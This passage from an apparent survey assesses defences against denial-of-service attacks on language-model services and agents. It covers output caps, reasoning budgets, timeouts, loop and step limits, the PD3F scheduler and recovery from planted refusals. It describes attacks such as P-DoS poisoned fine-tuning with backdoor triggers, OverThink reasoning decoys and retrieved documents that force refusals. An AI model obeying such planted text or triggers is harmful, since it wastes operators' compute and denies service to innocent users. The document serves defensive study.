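
| Output cap | Maximum increase | Longest possible answer |
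|---|---|---|
| 16,384 tokens | 33 times | 12,300 words |
| 4,096 tokens | 8 times | 3,100 words |
| 1,024 tokens | 2 times | 770 words |

The lowest cap could be enough for a customer-service chatbot, but it would cut off a long report or a large program. On many reasoning models, the cap also covers the reasoning, so the model may reach it on a hard question before giving an answer. Operators can reduce these problems by setting different caps for different tasks or letting users ask for the rest of an answer.

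A separate budget for reasoning tokens targets OverThink more directly. On factual questions from FreshQA, o1 normally used about 570 reasoning tokens, but used 7,150 under attack. A budget of 2,000 would limit use to about 3.5 times the normal amount. But o1 normally averaged 1,300 tokens on the murder mysteries, so the same budget would probably cut off some legitimate reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the budget on the user's question, because planted text could trick a system that also considers the retrieved page. They also suggest monitoring the reasoning for signs of a decoy, but didn't test either idea. A budget would do little against BadReasoner, which adds only a few hundred tokens.

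### Timeouts, rate limits and loop checks

A timeout stops a response or a tool after a fixed time, so it would end the hanging commands in the P-DoS agent tests. A timeout that is too short also stops legitimate slow work, such as a long series of software tests. On an overloaded server, timeouts can add to the load because applications often resend failed requests.

Rate limits restrict how much each account can use. Limiting tokens works better than limiting requests, since one attacked request can use as many tokens as 33 normal ones. Neither limit can contain the damage when thousands of innocent users' questions retrieve a poisoned page. A spending limit then protects the company's budget, but once it is reached, the application stops for everybody.

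A loop check looks for repetition in a model's output or an agent's actions. It should catch P-DoS output that repeats a phrase and a shopping agent that keeps clicking a broken button. Counting is harder to catch because every line differs. The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* is also harder to catch because its malicious tool requires a new step number each time. A strict check would also stop agents that repeat an action for good reason, such as checking whether a file has finished uploading. The software could instead wait for the upload itself and call the model only when the file is ready.

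Step limits are useful because an agent rereads its growing context at every step. For the earlier example of an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each step, a limit of 30 steps would keep the total input to at most

30 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (30 × 29) / 2 = 585,000 tokens

or about six times the amount for a normal task of 10 steps, compared with 57 times for 100 steps. But some legitimate tasks take hundreds of steps, while *Beyond Max Tokens* needed only about six calls to generate some 80,000 tokens. A limit on the total tokens for a task would cover both ways of wasting them.

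None of these limits helps against gibberish, which can be as short as a normal answer. The service could instead check the output's perplexity as the model writes and stop after a few dozen tokens of nonsense. This would take little extra computation, because the model already calculates a probability for each token. However, the check might also stop unusual but legitimate output, such as lists of passwords or serial numbers.

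### PD3F

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines scheduling with a flexible output limit. The system gives each user a separate queue and a reputation score. After each request, it compares the running time, GPU use, and input and output lengths with those of normal requests. If a request looks abnormal on both of its measures, the system lowers the user's score sharply, and the server handles requests from users with higher scores first. The paper calls this the input side, but the system can score a request only after running it, so it can't stop a new user's first attack.

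On the output side, the score determines when the system starts pushing the model to stop:

soft limit = L_min + (S / S₀) × (L_max − L_min)

where S is the user's score, S₀ is the starting score, L_max is the service's output cap and L_min is twice the average answer length. If the average answer is 300 tokens and the cap is 4,096, a user with half the starting score has a soft limit of 2,348 tokens. Past that point, the system makes EOS more likely, especially if the text is repetitive. This reverses what P-DoS training does, but it works while the model is writing and doesn't change the weights.

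Zhang and colleagues tested PD3F on six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They attacked the models with P-DoS and two kinds of resource-intensive prompt, optimised strings and the fluent prompts from *Crabs*. Under attack from the fluent prompts, a server with PD3F completed nearly 500% more ordinary requests per second than one that handles requests in order of arrival, and about 200% more than one that takes users in turn. Taking turns may therefore account for a good part of the benefit.

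Without the output stage, Llama 3.1 70B took three times as long to process all the requests during the P-DoS test.

The set-up probably exaggerates the gains. The server handled one request at a time, a setting chosen to maximise the defence's effect, so a single long answer delayed every request behind it. Real servers handle many requests together. PD3F also slowed Llama 3.1 70B when there was no attack, which the paper plays down. The model took two-thirds longer to process the same requests, although PD3F had little effect on most of the other models.

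It's also unclear whether any of the models were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues describe P-DoS as poisoned fine-tuning data, but they list only standard released models and don't describe fine-tuning them. They may have sent P-DoS's requests for long repetition to unpoisoned models, in which case they tested PD3F only on prompts that use a lot of compute.

PD3F's reputation score also works better against compute-heavy prompts than against poisoning. If an ordinary phrase triggers a backdoor, PD3F lowers the scores of the innocent users who typed it. It then makes them wait longer and cuts their later answers short, while other users get faster service.

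### Recovering from a refusal

An application can limit the damage from a planted refusal by keeping untrusted text away from the rest of the prompt. In the hotel example, it could ask the model the question separately for each of the five reviews, discard any refusal and combine the remaining answers. The planted review would then spoil only one of five answers. This needs more model calls, and it works poorly when the answer depends on facts from several documents.

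For planted text that stays in the conversation history, Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* advises developers to detect the refusal code, then reset the conversation or delete the offending turn. It also recommends keeping little history, raising an alert when refusals spike and quarantining sessions with repeated refusals.

If it isn't clear which message to delete, the application can start with the newest untrusted text or repeatedly test half of the remaining messages. Six tests can find a single harmful message among 64. Deleting one message preserves more of the user's work than starting again, though the user may still need information from the deleted text. Frichette also suggests removing known trigger strings before they reach the model, but this won't stop newly discovered ones.

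Switching to another model works only if the planted text doesn't affect that model too. It should often help against optimised blockers, which transferred poorly between models, but is much less likely to help against fluent ones. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, documents optimised on Llama 3 8B blocked 58% to 85% of the questions on nine models, including GPT-5.2. The application should therefore remove suspicious documents before switching. Frichette's alternatives are a stored answer, a fixed rule or a human, none of which requires a model to read the planted text.

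### Defences and effects

In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the defence against an attack with that effect, and the result is given after the word. "Plausible" means the defence should help at least some of the time, judging by how it works.

| Defence | Endless output | Overlong reasoning | Gibberish | Refusal | Stalled agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity check on incoming text | Tested: misses fluent prompts | No help | Plausible for rare-string triggers | Tested: misses fluent documents | No help |
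| Detector of planted instructions | Plausible | Tested: no effect | Plausible | Tested: misses fluent documents | Plausible |
| Rewording retrieved text | Plausible | Tested: reduces reasoning | Plausible | Tested: works on optimised documents | Plausible |
| Output cap | Tested: limits length | Plausible | No help | No help | Tested: little help |
| Reasoning budget | No help | Plausible | No help | No help | Plausible |
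| Timeout | Plausible | Plausible | No help | No help | Plausible |
| Rate limit per account | Plausible | Plausible | No help | No help | Plausible |
| Loop check | Plausible | Plausible | No help | No help | Plausible |
| Step limit | No help | No help | No help | No help | Tested: stops the loop at the limit |
| PD3F | Tested: helps, but perhaps only on healthy models | Plausible | No help | No help | Plausible |
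| Perplexity check on output | Plausible for repetition | No help | Plausible | No help | No help |
| Removing planted text and retrying | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible |
| Switching to another model | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Tested: weak against fluent documents | Plausible |
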